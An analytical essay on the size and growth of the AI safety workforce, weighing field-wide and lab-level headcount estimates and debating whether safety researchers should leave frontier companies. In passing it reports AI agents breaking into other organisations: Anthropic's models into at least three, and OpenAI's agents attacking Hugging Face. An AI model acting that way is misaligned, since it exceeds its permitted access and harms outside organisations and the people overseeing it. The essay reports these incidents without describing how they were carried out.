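On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Coxon had appealed to lab researchers in general, while Bengio addressed the people who care most about safety, many of whom do the companies' safety work. If they follow his advice, worry about AI risk could shrink the safety teams that outsiders want to see grow.

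A simple calculation shows when that would happen. Suppose a researcher does one unit of safety work a year inside a company. If she leaves, she does *q* units somewhere else, and her replacement does *r* units in her old job. The change in the total is

$$\Delta = q + r - 1$$

The total rises when *q* and *r* add up to more than one. To use invented numbers, if she is half as productive outside, without access to the company's models and computing power, and her replacement does 70% of what she did, the field gains 0.2 units. If the company leaves her post empty, the field loses 0.5 units. If the replacement comes from another safety organisation, the total also falls by whatever he was contributing there.

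The sum looks worse when many people leave together. A company can replace one experienced researcher fairly well, but not fifty in a month, so *r* falls. The outside organisations would also struggle to hire fifty people at once, so *q* falls for those who end up without a suitable job. But a mass departure would be much harder for the public and the government to ignore, which may be the main thing it could achieve.

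The case for leaving depends on how safety work helps a company in the race, as well as on how many hours of it get done. Safety research inside a company can make its products more reliable and easier to sell, and a respected safety team reassures recruits and regulators. Someone who thinks the race itself is the danger could reasonably accept less safety work in exchange for slowing the race down.

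Hubinger's conduct in September is a good argument for staying. He could speak with authority about whether Anthropic had a plan for superintelligence because making one is close to his job. If he had left two years earlier, his agreement with Coxon would have been an outsider's opinion. Staff also see models before anyone else, when a warning is most useful, and they can object to a release before it happens. The people who started Anthropic thought that OpenAI paid too little attention to safety and that they themselves had at best an outside chance of steering the world to something better. They left OpenAI and built another frontier company, which joined the race, and Bengio's supporters could cite that as a reason to leave the industry altogether.

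The argument for staying is weakest for someone whose warnings never change anything. A safety researcher who has objected to three releases and lost each time has reason to think her access gives her little influence. She might do more good at a government institute, where her test results could put outside pressure on a company. A researcher whose managers do delay releases when she asks would lose influence that no outsider has if she left.

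Some of the safety work that followed the summer's incidents involved both AI companies and outside researchers. Anthropic hired METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to investigate how Anthropic's models had broken into at least three other organisations. It could hire such a group only because people worried about AI risk had built one years earlier. METR is perhaps the best example of what that worry produces, because it already had the right skills when a company needed them.

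### Did the alarm frighten investors?

Huang's complaint that pessimism scares people away from investing in AI is easier to check than most versions of the distraction claim. If pessimism deterred investors as much as he says, 2026 should have been a bad year for raising money for AI.

In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. It also reported that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) put Nvidia's revenue for a single quarter at $115.8 billion. That was about double its revenue in the same quarter of 2025, and not far short of the $130.5 billion it made in the whole financial year to January 2025.

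Anthropic's flotation is a more direct test, because the loudest warnings of the year were about Anthropic. The company was worth $965 billion when Coxon resigned. On 19 November it sold shares to the public at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, over 50% more, and raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised this way. More than a thousand people, including Nobel laureates, have signed a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking, which came out the day before the sale. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), whose organisation led the statement, describe both in *AISN #86*. The statement could hardly have changed orders that investors had been preparing for weeks. But investors had also had ten weeks to think about Coxon and Hubinger, and American law requires companies to describe the risks to their business in the prospectus.

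None of this proves that alarm had no effect. It might even have helped attract investment, since staff who say their company's product could overpower humanity are also telling investors that it is very powerful. The record fits that idea somewhat better than Huang's, but it best fits the explanation that investors looked at revenue and ignored the argument.

Public opposition did stop some investment in 2026, but mostly for reasons other than AI risk. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first quarter, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites from the monitoring group Data Center Watch. This was months before Coxon's post. Lichtenberg also cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity prices, which is a separate concern from superintelligence.

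None of these investment totals separates money for safety from money for everything else, so we can't tell from them whether safety gained from the boom. The sums set aside for public-interest work on AI are much smaller. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November, and one per cent of that is about $810 million, four times what the ten philanthropies pledged in 2023. Its investors are buying a share of future profits, and the company decides how much of the money goes to keeping its models under control.

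## Counts of the whole field, organisation by organisation

The most detailed public count of people working on AI safety is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which he posted online in September 2025. He estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTE) worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work, or about 1,100 in all. In 2022 he had estimated 300 and 100, respectively.

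By these figures, the field nearly tripled in three years. Some of that growth is real, but some comes from changes in whom McAleese counted. The total also depends heavily on what qualifies as AI safety work.

### How McAleese made the count

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He then estimated each organisation's FTE from its team page, LinkedIn and the work it had produced. Where only some of the staff focused on AI safety, he guessed the fraction. He described the final number for each organisation as an intuitive guess.

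He also noted when each organisation started and, if it had shut, when. For every year from 2010 to 2025 he added up the FTE of the organisations that existed at the time, and then he fitted a curve to the yearly totals. Steady percentage growth fitted technical FTE best:

$$N(t) = N_0 \times 1.21^{\,t}$$

Here *N*₀ is the number of FTE at the start and *N*(*t*) is the number *t* years later. At 21% a year the field doubles about every 3.6 years. The number of technical organisations grew a little faster, at 24% a year.

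McAleese compared his new count with the model he had fitted in 2022. The model predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025, 22% below the 620 he found. The error came mainly from the model's starting level, since its curve passed through only about 200 researchers in 2022, when he had counted 300. At the model's growth rate of 28% a year, 300 researchers in 2022 would have become 629 by 2025, close to his new count.

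### Checking the table

McAleese published his estimates for every organisation, so others can check them. The technical table originally had 70 entries and a stated total of 645 FTE. Three groups had closed by 2025: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (10 FTE), the research side of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (10), and a group at New York University (5). Removing them leaves 620 FTE, the figure he compared with his old prediction.

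The 70 entries add up to 649, so the stated total was 4 too low. A bigger mistake was that Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, appeared twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. A reader noticed, and McAleese replaced the two entries with one entry of 30. That lowered the technical total to 629, or 604 without the closed groups.

Members of two organisations also disputed the table's figures. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, said the table's 10 FTE was a major undercount and estimated 18. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought the table's 25 was too high. The centre works on a wide range of ethics, governance and humanities topics, and perhaps a quarter of that work was relevant to the risks from advanced AI. In 2022, McAleese had cut his count for the centre from 10 to 4 after a reader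 raised a similar objection.

McAleese's estimate for Britain's AI Security Institute, 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTE, is harder to correct. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy, operations and strategy teams. But The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole institute at roughly 100 employees in May 2026. Both figures can be right only if they refer to different dates or count seconded staff and contractors differently.

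The table below applies these corrections one after another to the published figures, starting with 620 technical and 489 non-technical FTE.

| Correction | Change in FTE | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures, without closed groups | | 1,109 |
| Add up the technical entries correctly | +4 | 1,113 |
| Count Apart Research once, at 30 | −20 | 1,093 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI: 18 instead of 10 | +8 | 1,101 |
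| Leverhulme Centre: a quarter of 25 | −19 | 1,082 |
| AI Security Institute: 100 technical staff instead of 50 | +50 | 1,132 |

Together, the five corrections raise the total by 2%. Without the uncertain correction for the AI Security Institute, they lower it by about 2%. McAleese's revised total is 1,104, partly because he added four non-technical organisations. Correcting the table entry by entry is therefore unlikely to turn 1,100 into 500 or 3,000, unless the unchecked entries are wrong in the same direction.

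McAleese's estimates might be too low. Three of his technical entries, for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, have an alternative figure from the organisation or a reader. A reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at 40 or more instead of 30. McAleese gave the three a combined 90 FTE, and the alternatives add up to about 158. If he had underestimated every technical organisation by the same proportion, the technical total would be about 1,060. That's probably too high, because people are more likely to correct a number that looks badly wrong, and the AI Security Institute may have grown since he made his estimate.

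The non-technical table has the opposite weakness, since it includes organisations that also do a lot of other work. Its largest entry is the European AI Office, at 50 FTE, which helps enforce the European Union's AI law. It also lists the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute at 15 each, and both work largely on the harms AI already causes. In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk and excluded AI bias. He gave no definition in his 2025 count, and readers asked him to add one.

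### How fast the field is growing

The totals for earlier years are much less reliable than the 2025 total because McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. He gave DeepMind 30 technical FTE in 2025, so his data also show 30 for 2010, the year it started.

One reader who had been around the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 (56 in the table) was too high.

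Overestimating the starting count makes growth look slower. Growing from 56 technical FTE in 2015 to 604 in 2025 takes an average of 27% a year, while growing from 30 to 604 over the same period takes 35%.

The headcount chosen for 2015 also affects how the growth of safety work compares with that of capabilities work. Another reader estimated that capabilities work was growing by 30–40% a year, citing the number of machine-learning papers and OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. He concluded that technical safety work was growing more slowly. If the 2015 headcount for technical safety was 30 instead of 56, the two growth rates are about the same. Even then, the gap in headcount would keep widening, because the same percentage adds far more people to the larger group.

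For non-technical work, McAleese found that a straight line fitted well, and he also gave a growth rate of about 30% a year. These are hard to reconcile, because percentage growth falls over time when the same number of people is added every year. The 30% looks like an average over the whole period, since growth from 10 FTE in 2010 to 500 FTE 15 years later does average 30% a year. But his table puts all 10 of the 2010 FTE at DeepMind, which surely didn't have ten policy staff in the year it started.

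One reader thought the curves were starting to level off in 2025. McAleese answered that the year wasn't over, so the data didn't include organisations that would start in its last months. New groups are also harder to find, since they may not have a website yet.

The comparison with 2022 is also flawed because the two estimates cover different groups. The 2022 technical estimate included about 80 people who didn't belong to any listed organisation, such as independent researchers, trainees and some academics. The 2025 table has no such entry, apart from a couple of people listed by name. Without those 80, the 2022 figure would be about 220, and the number of technical staff at listed organisations would have nearly tripled by 2025 instead of doubling.

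The apparent fivefold growth of non-technical work is more doubtful. Of the 489 FTE in that table, 294 belong to organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese estimated 100 FTE for all non-technical work. Some of these organisations have certainly hired since then, but he also included organisations in 2025 that he had left out before, and he counted others more generously. One critic argued in 2022 that 100 was nearly twice the true figure.

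The founding dates are more informative than the yearly totals because they don't depend on guesses about past staffing. In the corrected table, about 440 of the 1,093 FTE (40%) are at organisations that started in 2023 or later, so a large part of the field is newer than the rise in public concern that followed GPT-4. The two government bodies already mentioned, in Britain and Brussels, account for 125 of the 440.

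This supports the view that worry brings people into the work, although ChatGPT could also explain much of the growth. New organisations also hire from older ones, so the 440 aren't all new to the field. For example, METR, a testing group, grew out of the Alignment Research Center.

### People outside AI safety organisations

The same member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI made a more serious objection, that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. The count omits many academics who study how to make AI systems safe but belong to ordinary computer science departments and never call their work AI safety. It also includes some staff at AI safety organisations who do other work, but he expected the omissions to matter more.

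He said Chinese groups were also largely missing from the technical table, including some that do call themselves AI safety groups. The table has one easily recognisable Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTE. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the research, says academic work on AI safety in China is growing. Another reader said dozens of organisations doing at least some relevant work were missing, and McAleese replied that he had never come across the ones this reader named.

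McAleese fully accepted the main objection. He said he was using staff at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. He gave the example of a researcher who splits her time between measuring how well language models perform and developing new alignment methods. The count leaves her out, even though she does real safety work. He said he might add an "other" category, as he had in his 2022 estimate.

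His critic replied that this example was too narrow, because some researchers work almost entirely on AI safety without calling it that. Leaving out one of these researchers lowers the count by a whole FTE, compared with a fraction for a part-time contributor.

Another reader estimated the undercount from McAleese's revisions. In 2022 McAleese thought there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but the 2025 data implied more than 100. If he keeps finding people who had been working on AI safety for years, the latest figure probably misses many people too. The reader suggested the true number might be 50–100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTE.

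McAleese gave two reasons for the revisions. He had found more organisations, which supports the reader's argument, but he had also changed his assumption about past staffing. In 2022 he assumed that organisations started small and grew steadily, while in 2025 he assumed that they had been their current size from the first day. The new assumption raises the figures for past years without identifying anyone the earlier count missed, so the reader's 50–100% is probably too high if it rests on the revisions alone.

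On Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, McAleese found 45 researchers who listed "AI governance" as an interest in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. Many probably spend only part of their time on it, and some work on matters far from catastrophic risk. Even so, the counts suggest that many academics who do this non-technical research aren't at the organisations in his table.

### What happens when a count includes academics

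A January 2023 estimate shows how much counting academics can change the total. Benjamin Hilton worked for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good. His *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) estimated the size of the field in three ways and combined the results.

| Method | Technical FTE (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTE (90% interval) |
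|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organisations | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Gavin Leech's method, which adds a share of academic research | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's 2022 list, slightly recategorised | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

To combine them, Hilton used the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. It gives less weight to one very high estimate than an ordinary average does. For technical work,

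$$\sqrt[3]{196 \times 580 \times 267} \approx 312$$

The same calculation for governance gives about 107, for a total of 419. Hilton reported about 400 FTE, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000.

The method that included academic research gave more than twice as many technical FTE as McAleese's list. If including academics raised the 2025 count by the same ratio, the 604 technical FTE would become about 1,300 and the whole field about 1,800. The ratio is very uncertain, because the intervals for the two methods overlap a great deal.

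Hilton used strict criteria, leaving out people who were still training, engineers who hadn't built their systems for safety research, even if safety researchers might use them, and anyone whose work reduces existential risk only indirectly, for example by making war between great powers less likely. He also estimated that about 800 more people worked in supporting roles at these organisations, but his 90% interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so that figure is little more than a guess.

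He spent about two days on the estimate and didn't think more work would help much. The figure in an earlier version was 300, and he thought the difference between 300 and 400 didn't matter to anyone choosing a career, since the field was tiny either way. That's reasonable for career advice but less helpful for measuring growth, because a change from 300 to 400 that comes entirely from better counting looks just like a year of rapid hiring.

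### "A few thousand people"

80,000 Hours now estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks. *Loss of control*, its guide to the danger that AI systems will seek power, gives this estimate and cites the 1,100 as a possible undercount, because the 2025 analysis includes only organisations that explicitly call themselves AI safety organisations. This slightly overstates how narrow the analysis was, since McAleese also included university groups and think tanks with broader aims.

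Most of the gap between 1,100 and a few thousand could come from differences in definition:

- McAleese estimated full-time equivalents, while 80,000 Hours refers to people. If 2,000 academics each spent a quarter of their time on AI safety, they would add 2,000 people but only 500 FTE.
- McAleese included only organisations he could find and recognise as relevant, while 80,000 Hours tries to include people elsewhere.
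- 80,000 Hours has a broad set of risks in mind. It says that not all of these people focus on power-seeking AI, and the dangers it describes include AI-assisted bioweapons and small groups using AI to seize power. A biosecurity specialist who works on AI might count for 80,000 Hours but be missing from McAleese's table.

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published in February 2026, repeats the estimate, but describes a few thousand people "focusing their work" on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. That sounds more like full-time work, so the difference between counting people and counting full-time equivalents may explain less of the gap than it first seems.

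Neither article shows how 80,000 Hours reached the figure. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the organisation, has said that it commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, but that these remain unpublished. He was "pretty confident", from knowing the organisations in the field, that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend).

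Todd's estimate makes the third difference in the list less important. If thousands of people work on misalignment alone, a broader set of risks isn't needed to explain why 80,000 Hours gets a higher number than McAleese. Most of the gap would have to come from people outside the organisations in McAleese's table, or people who work on the problem part-time. Todd knows the field well, but his estimate is an informed impression that nobody else can check.

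The estimates in Arb Research's review also imply a total in the thousands. The review divides technical research into agendas, or lines of work with a common aim, and gives a range of FTE for most of them. For instance, the range for removing dangerous knowledge from AI models is 10 to 50 FTE. The ranges for the 63 agendas that have one add up to about 1,100 FTE at the low end and 2,900 at the high end.

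That sum counts many people more than once, because a researcher who works on three agendas can appear in all three. Arb Research also spent only about two hours on each entry. The true total could therefore be below the low end. Even so, the low end suggests that 604 technical FTE is on the low side, unless many researchers work on more than one agenda.

The sum leaves out the largest group, the people who work on iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by repeatedly adjusting it in response to its output. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTE do this "in some sense". Much of the work happens in the teams at AI companies that turn a newly trained model into a product. Like the engineer who trains a model to follow instructions, these people do safety and capabilities work at once. Including everyone in Arb's estimate would nearly double McAleese's technical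 total.

None of these estimates is meant to cover everyone who works against present harms, such as content moderators, fraud investigators who deal with AI-generated voices, or most researchers who study bias. A separate count of those people would probably be much larger. These figures therefore can't show that work on extinction has outgrown work on current harms.

### Is a thousand people few?

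80,000 Hours compares the field to the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with 3,000–4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, with over 8,000. By that standard, even a few thousand people is a small number for a problem that might threaten everyone.

The comparison is useful only if the kinds of work are similar. One of McAleese's readers contrasted the 1,100 with the 690,900 full-time equivalents in green jobs in Britain in 2023. Another replied that green jobs aren't research jobs. They include people who address climate change directly by installing solar panels, while the AI safety counts include few people doing comparable hands-on work.

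McAleese preferred to compare the field with large technical projects. Using ChatGPT with web search, he found that about 3,000 researchers worked on the Human Genome Project and about 2,000 on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. He concluded from these figures that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. Another reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

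The genome project had an agreed goal and a method known to work, while AI safety researchers still disagree about which methods could control a system far more capable than people. The comparison therefore shows that 1,100 people can achieve a lot, but not that they are enough for this problem. The genome project also took 13 years, and some of the people who fear AI most think there are fewer than five left.

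### From 2025 to 2026

No new count of the whole field seems to have appeared in 2026. The closest is a March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which estimates staffing only at AI companies. An up-to-date figure therefore has to be extrapolated.

If technical work kept growing at 21% a year, the 620 FTE McAleese first published for September 2025 would have become about 750 by September 2026. Starting from the corrected 604 gives about 730. The non-technical figure is less certain, because linear growth of about 33 FTE a year gives about 530, while 30% growth gives 650. The whole field would then be roughly 1,260 to 1,400 FTE, by the same narrow definition as before.

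McAleese had made a similar extrapolation earlier, after a forum user called Vaipan asked in March 2024 what had become of the claim that only 400 people worked on AI safety. He applied 28% annual growth to his 2022 estimate for a year and a half, which gives about 580. He suspected the true number was much higher, because AI safety research at universities had probably grown faster than the organisations he had counted.

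An extrapolation for 2026 also assumes that nothing unusual happened that year, which is false. The summer's security breaches, the September alarm and the White House accord may have led to hiring, but some of the new jobs may have gone to people who already worked on AI safety. A new count would have to count newcomers separately to show how much additional work the year's worry produced.

The table puts the estimates in order of date. They aren't a single series, because they don't all count the same thing.

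| Date | What the estimate covers | Number | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | McAleese: technical and non-technical work on existential risk | 400 FTE (300 + 100) | Too low on technical work, because he missed organisations; perhaps too high on non-technical work |
| January 2023 | Hilton: direct work on existential risk | 400 FTE (90% interval 200–1,000) | Uncertain direction; strict rules leave out indirect work and support staff |
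| March 2024 | McAleese's 2022 estimate, extended at 28% a year | About 580 FTE | An extrapolation that carries over the errors of 2022 |
| September 2025 | McAleese: staff at organisations he identified | 1,100 FTE (600 + 500) | Too low, because it misses academics, Chinese groups and staff elsewhere |
| 2025 | Arb Research: technical research, summed over 63 agendas | 1,100–2,900 FTE | Too high, because it counts people in several agendas |
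| Undated | Todd: work on misalignment | Thousands of people | An informed impression with no published method |
| February 2026 | 80,000 Hours: work on major AI risks | A few thousand people | Broad definition and no published method |
| September 2026 | McAleese's technical count, extended at 21% a year | About 750 technical FTE | An extrapolation that ignores the events of 2026 |

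## Safety staff at the largest AI companies

In 2025, McAleese counted 85 full-time-equivalent technical safety staff at three of the largest AI companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Six months later, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson got a number more than four times as high and still found it alarmingly small.

In her column of 18 March 2026, Olson wrote that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives her count as roughly 373 people working full time on safety, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Olson called her comparison of the companies' staffing a rough estimate.

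According to Mentat, Olson didn't define a safety role or disclose how she counted. The summary also cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If her total includes those figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them.

The total number of employees is uncertain too. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post that repeated Olson's argument five days later, gave Anthropic about 1,500 employees. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimates 4,000 for the same quarter. If Olson also used a figure near 1,500 and Revelio's estimate is right, the four companies had about 13,500 employees and the safety share was 2.8%. But Revelio estimated that Anthropic had 1,341 employees at the end of 2024, when it had about 940. If the 2026 estimate is too high by the same proportion, the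 safety share was 3.0%.

### Why the two counts differ fourfold

Olson's total is 288 higher than McAleese's. About 185 of that difference is at OpenAI, where McAleese's figure is 15 people and the figure in later reports is 200. The combined figure for Anthropic and Google DeepMind rises less, from 70 to about 170.

Hiring can explain a small part of the difference. Revelio Labs estimates that Anthropic's whole workforce grew by 62% between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. If the safety teams at all three companies had grown that fast, McAleese's 85 would have become 138. That would still leave 235 people unexplained, and more if OpenAI and Google DeepMind grew more slowly than Anthropic.

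Definitions probably explain most of the rest. McAleese was looking for teams that worked full time on technical safety, and he estimated these companies' figures largely from their published research. Someone who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests or watches for fraudsters among its users may never publish a paper. OpenAI does a lot of this kind of work. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's safety systems group covered model alignment, tests for dangerous abilities, and rule-based rewards, which score a model's answers against written rules during training.

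Policy staff could also account for some of the gap. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* asked why McAleese had included Google DeepMind but not other frontier companies with safety or governance teams, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. McAleese said he would include more of them.

McAleese's count of 85 is closer to the number of people at these companies who research how to keep advanced AI under control, though it is probably an undercount. Olson's count of 373 is closer to the number whose job titles or teams relate to safety, some of whom may work on problems such as spam or rude chatbots.

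Replacing McAleese's figure of 85 with Olson's 373 would raise McAleese's total for the field from about 1,100 to about 1,400, and the share who work at the largest AI companies from 8% to 27%.

### A share of what?

Olson divided by the total number of employees, including salespeople, recruiters and accountants, who don't make AI models more powerful. The research group Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles in about a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* put the sales share of open roles at about 40% for both companies but only 6% for Google DeepMind, which leaves selling to the rest of Google. Open roles show whom a company wants to hire next, so sales probably makes up a smaller share of existing staff.

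The share of all staff who work on safety is a poor way to compare companies, because it depends on how many people each company employs outside research. Suppose two companies each employ 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety. One also employs 1,000 salespeople, while the other has none because its parent company sells its products. The safety share is 5% at the first and 10% at the second, even though they have the same number of researchers working on safety. If the first company hired another 1,000 salespeople, its safety share would fall to 3.3% without anyone moving from safety to capabilities.

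Measuring safety staff as a share of research staff avoids this problem, but Olson's total does not list research staff separately for any of the four companies. The table therefore shows what the safety share would be under three assumptions: that researchers and engineers make up all, half or a quarter of the 11,000. The last column is only approximate because McAleese's 85 excludes xAI and dates from six months earlier.

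| People in the denominator | Number | Safety share with 373 safety staff | Safety share with 85 safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 11,000 | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Half of staff | 5,500 | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| A quarter of staff | 2,750 | 13.6% | 3.1% |

The highest figure is nearly 18 times the lowest. Someone could accurately report that under 1% of these companies' staff work on safety, or that about one in seven of their researchers do.

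People usually mean to compare safety staff with capabilities staff. Olson's count gives about 28 other employees for each person in safety. But if only 2,750 people do research and engineering, subtracting the safety staff leaves 2,377, or about six for each safety worker. That group would still include some people who don't work on capabilities, such as those who keep the website running or build billing software.

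When the denominator is research staff, the numerator should include only research staff too. If 150 of Olson's 373 were policy staff and content moderators, for example, the share in the last row would be 8.1% instead of 13.6%.

A study of the résumés of 1,680 Anthropic engineers, described by BestHub, hints at which row is most realistic. If the study covered most of the company's engineers in 2026, they made up between a third and two fifths of its staff. This estimate involves a lot of guesswork and covers only one company, but it suggests that a quarter and a half are reasonable bounds for engineers' share of staff.

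In the same study, about 80% of the engineers had the title "Member of Technical Staff", which makes it hard for outsiders to do better. Someone who studies deceptive models can have the same title as someone who makes the next model faster, so a search of LinkedIn profiles won't reliably separate them.

Comparing the number of safety staff with the number of research staff is the better way to judge whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities research. Comparing it with the number of all staff is more useful for judging a company's priorities as a whole, because a company that hires 1,000 salespeople could have spent some of that money on safety.

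### Anthropic

Anthropic's total headcount is now fairly certain because the company had to report it to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports from the filing that the company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. These figures cover the whole company, including both researchers and salespeople.

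Anthropic would have needed 5.6 times as many safety staff to keep the same safety share over those 21 months. It may have hired that many, since it has recruited for safety throughout. But if its technical safety staff still numbered 40, McAleese's 2025 estimate, they would make up 0.8% of the company. At Olson's average share of 3.4%, it would have about 180 safety staff.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Former employees and others familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep that culture as it grew. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company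 remained true to its vision and had tried to make AI companies compete on safety.

Concern at Anthropic extends well beyond its safety teams. *Pacing the Frontier* had 533 signatories from Anthropic when it came out on 28 July. That is more people than Olson counted in safety at all four companies, and about a ninth of Anthropic's staff by Revelio's estimate for the second quarter. OpenAI had 330 signatories, also more than its reported number of safety staff. Signatories in other jobs could transfer to safety only if their managers let them and the safety teams have room.

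Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of how much work gets done. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company did six hours of interactive work for every hour by an employee. A safety researcher with a dozen agents may run experiments that used to take a small team. Capabilities researchers have agents too, so this doesn't necessarily change the balance between safety and capabilities work.

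The balance between safety and capabilities work might change if checking is harder to speed up than building. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Much safety work consists of checking whether a model has done what people wanted. If that still needs a human reader, less and less of the output could get a proper check even if the ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff stays constant.

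### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind is the hardest of the four to assess. McAleese counted 30 safety staff there, a reader thought there were 40 or more, and the figures attributed to Olson imply at most about 170 at DeepMind and Anthropic combined. It is also hard to decide whom to count, because Google's other divisions put the Gemini models into search, email and phones, and the people who protect users of those products may not work for DeepMind. Counting only DeepMind's staff would miss them, but using Google's total staff would mean comparing the safety team with a workforce that mostly has nothing to do with training AI.

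xAI has two or three safety staff, so one resignation would remove half or a third of the team. If OpenAI has 200 safety staff and xAI has three, a combined share of 3.4% does not accurately describe either company.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades AI companies on their safety practices. In its Winter 2025 edition, no company got an overall grade above C+, and none got better than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe, according to EA Crux Project's *Lab Safety Culture*. OpenAI had many times as many safety staff as xAI, yet neither got above a D for those plans. A team of 200 may do useful work without having a plan for controlling superintelligence, so staff numbers don't measure success.

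### How OpenAI's safety teams changed

OpenAI has the largest reported safety staff of the four companies and has reorganised it repeatedly. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team within days, saying it would integrate the work more deeply into the rest of its research.

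In February 2026 OpenAI closed another team, Mission Alignment, after 16 months, according to the newsletter Memorandum, which credits the news to Platformer. The team's seven members worked to make sure that the company's work benefits humanity. OpenAI moved them to other jobs and made their leader, Josh Achiam, its "chief futurist", according to Intelligibberish. Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller* reports, with some scorn, that the company called this a routine reorganisation.

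It is unclear how many safety workers OpenAI lost by closing Mission Alignment. A narrow count of technical staff might never have included the team's seven members. Achiam's new job is to study how the world will change in response to AI, which a broad count would include as forecasting work if he aims to reduce risk. The number of people in teams with safety-related names fell by seven, but the amount of safety work could have fallen by anywhere from zero to seven full-time equivalents.

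A much larger change came in July, when Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Wired first reported the change. According to Stan, it was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain became interim head.

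### The dispute over Preparedness

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain the danger. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and added that nobody seemed to have lost a job. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people in charge of biological risk and cyber risk.

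The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told the website that had published Constantin's article, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The website admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its story.

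The Financial Times and OpenAI both describe senior people who each handle one kind of danger, but they disagree about whether those people and their staff still form a team. A headcount based on the Financial Times account would put zero people in Preparedness, while one based on OpenAI's account would put as many there as before.

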